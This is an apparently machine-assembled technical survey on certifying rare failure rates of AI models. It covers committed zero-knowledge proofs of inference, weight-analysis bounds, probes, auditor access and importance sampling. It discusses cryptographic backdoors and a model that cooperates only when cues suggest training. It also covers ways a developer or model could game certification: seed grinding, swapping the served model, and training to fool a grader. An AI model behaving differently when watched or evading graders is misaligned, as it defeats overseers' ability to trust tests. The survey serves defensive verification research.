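A simpler defence is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this works under certain smoothness conditions if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can also corrupt the model's outputs on all inputs near a chosen input, with no noticeable loss of accuracy under D.

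### Does ordinary training produce such triggers?

Ordinary training often produces a milder version of the problem. Many image classifiers give the wrong answer after a small, carefully chosen change to a picture, and the altered pictures can be rare under D. Anyone may be able to find and exploit these changes, while using a cryptographic backdoor requires the key.

Training seems unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographic systems nearly always come from careful design, and that small changes in implementation can destroy their security. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their impossibility proof. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in the informal sense that people struggle to work out what the networks do.

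Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem implies that even honestly trained networks of the type they study contain pairs of different inputs that have nearly identical outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. This is why a backdoored network can look so much like an honest one. A grader would not necessarily count the pairs as failures, and after honest training nobody has a key to find them. They become a practical danger when a malicious trainer has planted one, and it is hard to tell from the weights whether that has happened.

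Christiano and colleagues are more concerned about a trigger that needs no key. A model might learn to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and to stop cooperating when those cues are missing. Ordinary use could then set off the failure without any attacker. Cryptography wouldn't hide such a trigger from a tester who removed the cues, but the tester would first have to guess what they were.

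Their positive results don't carry over directly to this case, because training, rather than chance, determines the trigger. They also doubt defences that learn a new model from the suspect one, since a similar learning process produced the problem. Unlike the bank, the defender has access to the training data and the record of training. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this information might make detection feasible even when the finished model is hard to interpret.

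## Committed models and inputs: what a checkable proof of testing shows

A developer can get a flawed model certified by answering every question as a flawless model would, because a tester with black-box access can't tell which model produced the answers. A commitment prevents this. Before testing starts, the developer publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights. Every later result must then come with a proof that the weights with that fingerprint produced it.

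The fingerprint usually comes from a hash function of the kind Herman and Rothblum's protocol relies on, so the developer can't feasibly find other weights that match it. In one common design, the Merkle tree, the developer splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. That last hash, typically 32 bytes long, is the commitment. The developer can later reveal one block and the few hashes needed to recompute the commitment from it, and anyone can check that the block belongs to the committed data.

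### The protocol

Suppose the two sides have agreed on D, the grader, ε and α. The test then runs as follows.

1. The developer commits to the weights and to the grader's program.
2. The tester draws a random seed, for example by tossing a coin 256 times, and sends it to the developer.
3. An agreed program, the sampler, turns the seed into n inputs from D, where n is about 3/ε.
4. The developer runs the model on all n inputs, grades the outputs and counts the failures.
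5. The developer returns the count with a succinct proof that the committed model and grader produce it on those inputs.
6. The tester checks the proof and issues the certificate if the count is zero.

The set F of failing inputs is already fixed when the seed arrives, so if μ is above ε, the n inputs all miss F with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, as in ordinary random testing. Otherwise, the developer can pass only by forging a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order of commitment and challenge for language models. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, it reports a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁷ that a false result is accepted, which is negligible compared with an α of 5%.

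A 256-bit seed can't supply 3 million independent inputs, so the sampler has to stretch it with a pseudorandom generator. This is safe if the generator is secure. If a model passed noticeably more often on the generator's inputs than on truly random ones, running the model would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which a secure generator rules out. The seed should also fix the random numbers used to choose the model's words. Otherwise, a developer whose model fails half the time on some prompt could keep generating answers until one passed.

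The tester no longer runs the model and doesn't need to see the weights, since many of these proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal only that the claim is true. But the developer still has to run about 3/ε tests, and now also has to prove their results.

### Why spot checks are not enough

Skipping the proof would be simpler. The developer could commit to a table of all n outputs and verdicts, and the tester could repeat a random sample of the runs. If 1% of the rows are false, 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

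A developer can cheat by falsifying far less than 1% of the entries. If the failure-rate limit ε is one in a million, a model at that limit fails about three times in 3 million tests, so changing three verdicts gives it a clean record. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, the tester would have to repeat about 1.9 million runs. In a much longer table with the same share of false rows, it would take about 3 million. In general, catching false entries that make up a fraction ε of a long table takes about 3/ε checks, which is about as many runs as the tester wanted to avoid.

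The same thing happens inside a single run. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a model with 7 billion parameters does on the order of 10¹³ multiplications and additions to process 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). One false result near the end can turn a failure into a pass.

Spot checks inside every run take little computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along randomly chosen paths through the network. For Meta's Llama-2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds. Checking took about 12 milliseconds, so a tester could check all 3 million runs in around 10 hours. But a random path can miss the step that the developer altered. If only three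 runs are false, each check needs about a 63% chance of exposing a false run for the tester to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The check must meet that 63% even when the developer has changed as little as possible.

### How one error spreads

Succinct proofs also rely on random checks, but they first encode the computation so that a single error shows up almost everywhere the tester might look.

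Suppose the computation has N steps. For each step, let e be the difference between the result the developer wrote down and the correct one. In an honest run every e is zero. A tester who looked at a few of them at random would probably miss a single nonzero one, so the tester instead picks a random number r and asks for the value of

e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + e_N r^(N−1).

If all the errors are zero, the expression is zero for every r. If any error is nonzero, the expression is a polynomial of degree at most N − 1, so it is zero for at most N − 1 values of r. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, which in many systems has about 77 digits, so there are more than 10⁷⁶ values of r to choose from. Three million runs of 10¹³ steps each give N = 3 × 10¹⁹, so the chance that a false step goes unnoticed is below 10⁻⁵⁶.

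The tester can't add up 3 × 10¹⁹ terms or simply trust the developer's total, but can check that total using a method called sumcheck, one of the main building blocks that Xia and colleagues describe. Each term is identified by a binary number of about 65 bits, and the formula for a term is extended so that it also works when a "bit" is a number other than 0 or 1. The developer claims a total and sends a simple formula g(t) for the sum of the terms with the first bit set to t. The tester checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, picks a random t, and asks the developer to justify the value g(t).

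If the claimed total is false, g must also be false, because otherwise the two halves wouldn't add up to that total. A false formula of low degree agrees with the true one at only a few values of t, so the developer almost certainly now has another false claim to defend. Each round removes one bit, so after about 65 rounds the claim concerns a single point, which the tester checks against the committed data. This requires a commitment that can be opened at points outside the original list of values.

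Sumcheck suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. For other operations, the prover typically shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values.

These guarantees apply to the mathematics, but the code can still omit part of it. Xia and colleagues report that in the reworked version of zkLLM they tested, the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone altered the weights.

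### Why the seed must come last

Trying seeds until one gives a clean run has the same effect as rerunning a failed test. With 20 seeds to choose from, a developer whose model's failure rate is exactly at the limit again has a 64% chance of success, and the proof for the chosen seed is still valid.

The problem is worse if the developer sees the inputs before fixing the weights and can train the model on them. Early work left this gap open. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, had developers publish a model's results on a dataset along with a hash of its weights and a proof connecting the two. They demonstrated this on small models, including image classifiers and a language model, and used some public benchmarks as datasets. Such a proof shows that the developer has weights that achieve the score, but not that those weights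 do as well on inputs the developer hadn't seen. Liang and colleagues close the gap by having the auditor choose the test sequences only after the developer commits to the weights.

If the seed is computed by hashing the commitment, so that no live tester is needed, the developer can change an unimportant weight to get a new commitment and therefore a new seed. A model with twice the permitted failure rate passes on about one seed in 400. With ε at one in a million, each failed attempt ends after 500,000 runs on average, so the developer would expect to succeed after roughly 200 million runs and would need to prove only those in the last attempt. To keep α at 5% against a developer who could try a trillion seeds, the test would need about 31/ε clean runs instead of 3/ε. Having the tester draw the seed and limiting how many models the developer can submit takes fewer runs.

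### Where the inputs come from

The proof shows that the model passed on the inputs the sampler produced, so a biased sampler makes the certificate worthless. If D is a month of messages to a chatbot, the developer often holds the only copy of the log and could leave out unfavorable messages before committing to it. Someone else, such as a customer or a company that hosts the service, should commit to the log. The seed then picks entries from it, and that party opens only those entries.

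That party has to keep the log from the developer until the weights are fixed. A developer who trained on every message in the log might achieve a tiny failure rate on it, and the certificate would be true, but it would be weak evidence of the failure rate on next month's messages. A commitment also prevents only later changes to the log, and can't show that the log is complete.

If the prompts come from a program, such as another language model that writes realistic questions, there is no log to protect. The tester can run the program on the seed, or the developer can include the program in the proof, which takes more computation.

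### Running the grader inside the proof

A proof can easily include a list of forbidden words and can also include a trained classifier, but it cannot include a human moderator. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor chooses the measure, and their examples include a safety score computed from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word. They report that the model's output stage, where such scores attach, accounts for only 0.1 to 1.5% of the proving time.

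Scores like these measure how the model responds to text the auditor supplies. Judging a long answer that the model wrote usually requires another language model, and proving the grader's run could take as much computation as proving the first model's. If the best grader belongs to a different company, that company also has to commit to the grader's weights and produce proofs.

The grader can also raise false alarms, so people still have to review every output it flags. The developer could open only those outputs to the reviewers and prove that the grader passed all the others. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because a developer who has the grader before committing to the weights can train the model to fool it.

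### Is the deployed model the committed one?

A dishonest developer could commit to a flawless model, pass the test, and serve a different one. South and colleagues suggest two remedies. The service can provide a proof, with each reply or after a delay, that the committed model produced it. Alternatively, users can later challenge the service to prove this for particular replies.

Random challenges work well against a developer who has swapped the model for everyone. If the developer uses the other model on only a fraction ε of queries, the tester needs about 3/ε challenges, for the same reason as with spot checks on a table. To rule out rare substitutions, the service has to prove every reply or the tester has to trust something else. One option is secure hardware that reports which software it is running. Xia and colleagues point out that it is fast but requires trust in the chip's maker,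 and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that, according to Nvidia, its H100 chip's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

Even an honest service may not match its commitment exactly. Most models run in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can vary between machines, while provers generally use an integer version. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. None of the 192 replies produced with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the integer model's preferred word at every position. A looser check accepts such differences but gives a weaker guarantee. For rare failures, it is safest to serve the integer model that passed the test, since the floating-point version may have a different F.

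A valid proof also doesn't show that the model has a large model's capabilities. Xia and colleagues note that a provider can choose weights that make a big network behave like a much smaller one. The failure-rate certificate would still be correct for that model. In the extreme case, a model that refuses every request could receive a certificate for never giving harmful advice.

### The state of proved inference

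General-purpose proof systems are far too slow for this. *Jolt Atlas*, a 2026 paper on a prover designed for neural networks, puts their overhead at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the original computation. Specialised provers exist largely to avoid this overhead. One of the first, zkCNN, took 88 seconds to prove one run of an image classifier with 15 million parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). In 2024, zkLLM proved a pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

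Each pass yields only one new token, so early estimates of the time needed to prove a whole answer were discouraging. *DiFR* (2025) cites a figure of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) instead prove the finished sequence as a whole, which avoids starting again for every token.

The largest model in the table below is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

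| System | Largest model | Proving speed | Checking time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 110 tokens a second, one H100 | 17 seconds | 72–94× |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31B | 53 tokens a second, one H100 | 0.16–0.65 seconds | not stated |
| zkLLMPoT | 13B | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, one A100 | under 0.5 seconds | not stated |
| zkLLM | 13B | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, one A100 | 2.4 seconds (7B model) | 249–341× (one layer of a 7B model) |
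| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270M | 86 tokens a minute, CPU server | 1–3.7 seconds | 24× to about 1,000× |

The evidence behind these rows varies a lot. Attestable is a start-up, and noze found neither public code for repeating its measurements nor the name of its proof system. Liang and colleagues timed each operation separately on synthetic data and added up the results. Xia and colleagues reran DeepProve and got 57 tokens a minute, compared with the 64 its developers had reported on a comparable setup. FlashProve's code is public, and its team has machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all agree.

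*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, rated proofs of inference as still needing research and development. It described their overhead as orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. FlashProve came out two months later with an overhead of 72 to 94 times. That would still be too high for most everyday traffic, but a certification test incurs it only once.

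### What a certificate would cost

FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second on an H100, so a test with 1,024 tokens in its prompt and answer combined would take 9.3 seconds to prove. A server with one H100 rents for $3.83 an hour at immers.cloud, but FlashProve needs more memory than that server has, so the real price would be somewhat higher.

| | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests needed (95% confidence) | 29,956 | 3.00 million |
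| H100 hours | 77 | 7,700 |
| Cost of proving | about $300 | about $30,000 |
| Checking, on one 24-thread machine | 7 hours | 30 days |
| Total size of the proofs | 560 GB | 56 TB |

With 100 GPUs, the developer could finish the larger job in a little over three days. The one-off commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, so it adds almost nothing to the total time.

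With other proof systems, the total differs. At the speed Liang and colleagues report for a 13-billion-parameter model, 3 million tests of 512 tokens each would cost about $260,000 on rented A100s, and those tests only score supplied text. At the speed Attestable claims, 3 million tests of Gemma 4 31B at 1,024 tokens each would cost about $62,000. The same Gemma tests without proofs would cost about $830 at FriendliAI's prices for that model (2026), if prompts and answers are equally long.

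The FlashProve estimate leaves out the grader, and including it could double the cost. Answers of 10,000 tokens would multiply the cost by about ten if the speed stayed the same. A developer who wants a model with half the permitted failure rate to pass nine times in ten needs 25.5/ε tests, which brings the cost for a permitted rate of one in a million to about $250,000 before grading. A large AI company could afford any of these costs.

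Checking the proofs is more work for the tester than the protocol suggests. FlashProve produces a separate proof for each request, and a single CPU thread takes 21 seconds to check one. The table's figure of 30 days assumes that the machine checks 24 proofs at once. Checking only a random sample of the proofs would bring back the problem with spot checks, because the developer could hide the three failures behind three invalid proofs that the sample might miss.

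To make the tester's work very small, the developer has to combine the individual proofs into one proof that they are all valid. South and colleagues describe this step and warn that it can require a lot of computation. If a general-purpose proof system multiplies computing time by 100,000, proving that a 21-second check succeeded would take about 24 days of computing for each request. To be practical, this approach needs proofs whose checks can themselves be proved with little computation, or a way to cover many requests with one proof from the start.

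Cheaper proofs would lower the cost of each test but not the number of tests the certificate requires. At FlashProve's speed, certifying a failure rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion tests and about $30 million of GPU time. Avoiding those tests would require a proof about all inputs at once, based on what a model with those weights can and can't do.

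## Analysis of the weights: bounds that do not rest on samples

A tester who can read a model's weights might certify it without any random tests, by proving that it never fails. It is also enough to prove that every failing input lies in some set S whose probability under D is at most ε, because the failure rate μ is then at most ε. Suppose a tester proves that a network steering a drone gives wrong commands only at speeds above 200 km/h, and that under D only one reading in a billion is that fast. The tester has then shown with certainty, without running the network, that its failure rate is at most one in a billion.

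The tester also has to know the probability of S. If D has a formula, the tester can calculate this probability, and if D is last month's messages, a program can count the ones in S. But a tester who knows D only through samples still needs about 3/ε samples to bound the probability of S, so the proof saves only the work of running the model and grading its outputs.

### Logic puzzles inside a network

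Having the weights doesn't make such a proof easy to find, because a neural network can encode any logical formula. Take three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Most networks are built from units that add up their weighted inputs and replace any negative total with zero. Three such units can each check one clause of the formula, giving 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

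v₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b)

v₂ = max(0, a − c)

v₃ = max(0, b + c − 1)

A fourth unit combines them:

y = max(0, 1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃).

The output y is 1 when the whole formula is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the grader counts y = 1 as a failure. Of the eight possible inputs, only (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) make the formula true, so if all eight are equally likely, μ is 1/4.

We can try all eight inputs, but the same construction turns a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses into a network of 401 units with about 10³⁰ possible inputs. This network fails on some input exactly when the formula can be true, and deciding whether a formula can be true is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. An efficient method that worked for every network would also efficiently solve many other problems for which decades of research have found no efficient method.

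Finding the exact failure rate means counting the inputs that make the formula true. When every clause has only two variables, as here, a fast algorithm can tell whether any such input exists, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for counting them. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) cite a proof by Marzari and colleagues that exact counting for neural networks is as hard as any problem of this type, but add that the proof doesn't show which cases can be solved in practice.

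A certificate needs only an upper bound on the failure rate, not an exact count of failures, but even an upper bound can be hard to compute. If a formula with 20 variables can be true at all, the matching network fails on at least one input in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. To tell a flawless network from one that fails at this rate, the tester has to find out whether the formula can be true. Many computer scientists assume that, as formulas grow, no method can settle all of them much faster than trying every combination of values (the strong exponential time hypothesis). If they are right, the worst-case time needed to analyse the weights also grows almost in proportion to 1/ε.

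Access to the weights can therefore improve on random testing only if the model has structure that the tester can exploit. Trained networks may well have such structure, but in some kinds of network a malicious developer can hide a backdoor that no efficient analysis of the weights can reveal.

### Dividing the input space

One way to exploit structure is to prove things about many inputs at once. In the small network above, if a = 1 and c = 0, then v₂ is 1, so y is 0 whatever b is. If a = 0 and b = 0, then v₁ is 1, so y is 0 whatever c is. These two groups contain half of all inputs, so μ is at most 1/2. Checking the remaining inputs one at a time gives the exact value of 1/4.

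Boetius and colleagues automate this for inputs such as speeds and distances, using a technique called branch and bound. Their program starts with one box that contains every possible input and calculates limits on what the network can output anywhere in the box. If the limits show that every input in the box is safe, or that every input fails, the program sets the box aside and records its probability. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tries again, starting with the most probable boxes. At every stage,

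Pr[boxes proved to fail] ≤ μ ≤ 1 − Pr[boxes proved safe].

The tester can stop at any time and still have valid bounds, which are certain rather than 95% likely.

The method depends on tight limits for each box. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms as unrelated can limit the result only to between −1 and 1. Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, which bounds each unit by straight lines rather than constants, so many such terms cancel.

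They tested the program on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that together form a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 units. The table gives bounds on how often three of the networks break a safety rule when all inputs are equally likely. They computed these bounds on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The exact rates come from Marzari and colleagues, who used more powerful hardware.

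| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Random testing would be much faster at these rates. For the second network, 5,000 random tests would more likely than not give an upper bound of 0.29% or lower at 95% confidence, and a desktop computer can run a network this small 5,000 times in well under a second. Analyzing the weights takes an hour longer, but the resulting bound is certain.

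The bounds also tighten slowly. Most of the undecided boxes lie along the border between safe and failing inputs. With five inputs, this border has four dimensions, so covering it with boxes half as wide takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes but only halves the undecided probability. At this rate, running for an hour instead of ten seconds (360 times as much computing) should narrow the gap between the bounds by a factor of about 4.4. The actual factors were 4.4, 16 and 5.4. With 360 times as many random tests, the error of a sampled estimate shrinks by a factor of 19.

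Each further input makes this worse, since with d inputs the number of boxes grows by a factor of about 2^(d−1) each time their width halves. For an image with thousands of pixels, splitting is impractical unless the program can settle very large boxes. It can do that if the network is safe by a wide margin almost everywhere. Branch and bound then beats sampling, because a bound of one in a billion may take no longer to prove than a bound of one in a hundred.

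Boetius and colleagues also tested the method's limits on networks that predict from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The program had to prove whether the predictions met a fairness standard for men and women. It finished in under half an hour with seven facts about each person, but ran past the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations.

The number of units had much less effect on the running time. It made little difference on a version with four facts per person, where the largest network had a single layer of 10,000 units. But the larger networks were no better at the task, so they may not have learned anything more complicated. Boetius and colleagues say that a proper test of size would need harder data.

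The program would be difficult to apply to a chatbot for two other reasons. It needs a D for which it can calculate the probability of any box, and nobody has a formula for doing that with users' messages. It also does not account for rounding errors in those probabilities, and those errors could matter for a bound of 10⁻⁹.

### Proofs built on an explanation of the model

Branch and bound treats every network the same way. Someone who understands how a particular network does its job might find a much shorter proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain this understanding from the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) Turns such explanations into proofs for very small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest.

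The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting points. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. They all seemed to work the same way, by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. Attention rose by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, so a model given 7, 12, 50 and 31 attends almost entirely to the 50.

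Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The brute-force proof doesn't use it and runs the model on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that these models combine their inputs by a kind of weighted average. Because of this, a model must be right on an input if it is right on all the simpler inputs that contain only that input's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the range of numbers, rather than the fourth power.

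Shorter proofs check even fewer cases and use worst-case bounds for the rest. The table gives averages over the 151 models for some of the proofs. The guaranteed accuracy also gives an upper limit on μ, because any input a proof doesn't cover counts as a failure.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Upper limit on μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 4.7% |
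| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Sub-cubic, with two parts of the model simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors this causes | 2²² | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less computing than brute force, but its limit on μ, 4.7%, is nearly 60 times the true failure rate. A tester could certify the same limit at 95% confidence with 63 random tests and no failures. For these models, the proofs are far from competitive with sampling, and proving a limit of one in a million would require a nearly complete explanation of the model.

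The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. These leftovers are small and look like noise, and in practice they mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They expect the same problem in larger networks, where errors can build up over many layers.

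They did find that better explanations led to tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, where a good explanation gives a tight bound through a short proof. A bound can be used this way even if it is far too loose for a safety certificate.

### Estimates from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest assuming that unexplained errors are typical rather than worst-case. The result would no longer be a proof, but it could be much closer to the truth. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has developed this idea. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate a network's average output, including the probability of a rare event, without running the network on any inputs.

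The first layer shows how this is possible. Suppose the inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. If a unit adds them up with weights w₁, w₂, and so on, the total is also normally distributed, with mean zero and variance w₁² + w₂² + … . The formula for the normal distribution then gives the probability that the total is more than 4.75 standard deviations above zero, about one in a million. This calculation takes no longer for a rare event than for a common one.

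In later layers the totals no longer follow a normal curve exactly. Wu and colleagues track the totals' means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution is from normal, and update them layer by layer. Tracking more cumulants takes more computing but usually makes the estimate more accurate, especially for wide networks.

They prove that for networks of a fixed depth with random weights, their best algorithm eventually needs less computing than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used standard units. At a width of 256, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same computing for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. With eight, the most elaborate version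 did worse than sampling.

The advantage grew for rare events. One version used about as much computing as 5,695 random samples, which would almost always miss an event with a probability of one in 570,000. Its typical error on events that rare was under 30%. It beat sampling and the other methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower than that.

These are estimates rather than certificates. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds their squared error, but only on average over all random choices of the weights, so a particular network can be an exception. Someone who knew the algorithm could look for weights that make its estimates wrong. Training also selects weights for what they do, so they are no longer random. Wu and colleagues list both trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. They think it may be possible to solve them by separating the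 structure created by training from the remaining randomness, probably using the training record.

They conjecture more broadly that, given the history of how a network's weights came about, reasoning from the weights can match or beat any other way of estimating the network's behaviour. They acknowledge that this is a bold claim. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play a game.

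If the conjecture is even partly right, its main use may be in training. Ordinary training uses sampled inputs, so it can't teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in the samples. An estimate calculated from the weights would include the disaster's probability, and training could reduce it. As a first step, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. A developer who lowered μ this way would still need another method to certify the result.

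### Probes and Srivastava's theorem

A much simpler use of the model's internals is a probe, a small program that looks at the intermediate computations on an input and reports whether a trigger is present. Srivastava argues that a probe removes the barrier to estimating a model's average loss in use. Let γ be the share of triggers that the probe catches plus the share of other inputs that it correctly passes, minus one. A perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. According to the theorem, the estimate is within ε_R of the true average loss with probability at least 1 − η if the tester has

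18/(γ²ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

inputs from actual use and the same number from testing. The formula doesn't include the trigger's probability, which is why Srivastava presents it as a way around the limits on black-box testing.

For a perfect probe, with ε_R = 0.001 and η = 0.05, the formula requires about 99 million inputs from each source. For an accuracy of one in a million, it requires 99 trillion. A tester who has inputs from actual use could instead run the model on them and average the losses, without a probe. By a standard inequality, 1.84 million inputs are then enough for an accuracy of 0.001. Certifying that μ is at most 0.001 takes only 2,995 tests if none of them fails.

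The proof is also incomplete because it relies on a correction for the probe's mistakes that doesn't work in general. Suppose 1% of inputs are triggers, the model fails on exactly those inputs, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and non-triggers. The true failure rate is 1%, but the corrected estimate converges to about −0.8% as the data grows.

Even with a perfect probe, the tester needs triggers in the test data to measure the loss on them. If triggers make up one test input in a billion, a test set of 99 million will probably contain none. The proof doesn't account for this because it counts every test input towards the estimate of the loss on triggers.

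A probe could still help with certification if someone proved that it flags every failing input. The flagged inputs would then be a containing set S. Measuring the probe's accuracy on known triggers isn't enough, because undiscovered triggers may produce different activations.

### How much access auditors should have

None of these methods can yet certify a large language model, so the case for giving auditors the weights currently depends on other benefits. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with the weights can run stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its outputs, and train it further to see whether its usual refusals hide harmful abilities. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, the code, and the results of the developer's own tests.

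Access to the weights and training data would make audits much better at finding failures. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failing. The training data might contain the phrase that triggers a backdoor. But as with red-teaming, a search that finds nothing doesn't by itself put an upper bound on μ.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and the results describe how the system actually behaves. The same methods work on any model, whatever its internal design. An analysis of weights, by contrast, is relevant only if the service uses those weights.

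Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The most serious is that someone could steal the weights, which a company may have spent enormous sums to train. A thief needs only a copy of them to run the model without its safeguards. Auditors who study weights also need expensive hardware and rare skills. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could work without taking a copy, either through an interface that lets them run calculations on the weights or on the developer's premises under legal agreements like those that financial auditors sign.

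A developer could also keep the weights secret by running an agreed analysis, such as branch and bound, on committed weights and giving the auditor a zero-knowledge proof of the resulting bound on μ. But with a general-purpose proof system, proving the one-hour analysis of a collision-avoidance network would take at least 11 years of computing. Until such proofs become much faster, letting the auditor run the analysis on the developer's premises takes less computing.

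## Importance sampling with guarantees: what the proposal distribution must supply

A tester who suspects that a self-driving car fails on ice can run most of the tests on ice, then correct the result for how rarely the car will drive on it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It can cut the number of tests needed to estimate a rare failure rate from millions to hundreds. But if the car also has a fault that the tester didn't suspect, the estimate can be badly wrong even though it looks precise.

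The tester draws n inputs from a proposal distribution q instead of D and weights each failure by its likelihood ratio, D(x)/q(x). The estimate of μ is the sum of these weights divided by n. If q makes an input a thousand times more common than D does, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. On each draw, a failing input x turns up with probability q(x) and contributes D(x)/q(x), so its average contribution is D(x). Adding these averages over all of F gives μ, but only if q can produce every failing input that D can.

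Suppose D is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model fails on every input above 4.75. Its failure rate is about one in a million, so plain sampling needs about 100 million tests for a typical error of 10%. If the tester instead draws from a normal distribution with mean 4.75 and the same standard deviation, half the inputs fail. A failure at 4.75 has a weight of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and failures further out have smaller weights. About 540 tests then give the same accuracy.

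The best possible proposal is D restricted to F. Every input it produces fails and every weight equals μ, so a single test gives the exact answer. But writing this proposal down requires knowing F and μ, which the tests are meant to determine.

Practical methods build an approximation from failures they have already found. The cross-entropy method starts with an easier event, such as two cars coming within ten metres of each other. It fits a proposal to the inputs that caused the event, draws new inputs from that proposal, and repeats with stricter events until it reaches collisions. Arief and colleagues point out that the result depends on which family of distributions the tester fits and on whether the fitting converged. If the family is unsuitable or the fitting did not converge, the final proposal can leave out a whole cause of failure.

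### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Now suppose the model also fails on every input below −4.26, which D produces about once in 100,000 draws. The true failure rate across both regions is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The tester knows only about the failures above 4.75 and keeps the same proposal.

After 10,000 tests, the tester has seen about 5,000 failures. The estimated failure rate is close to 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval of about 5% either side, but the true rate is 11 times higher. Running more tests narrows the interval without moving it towards the true rate.

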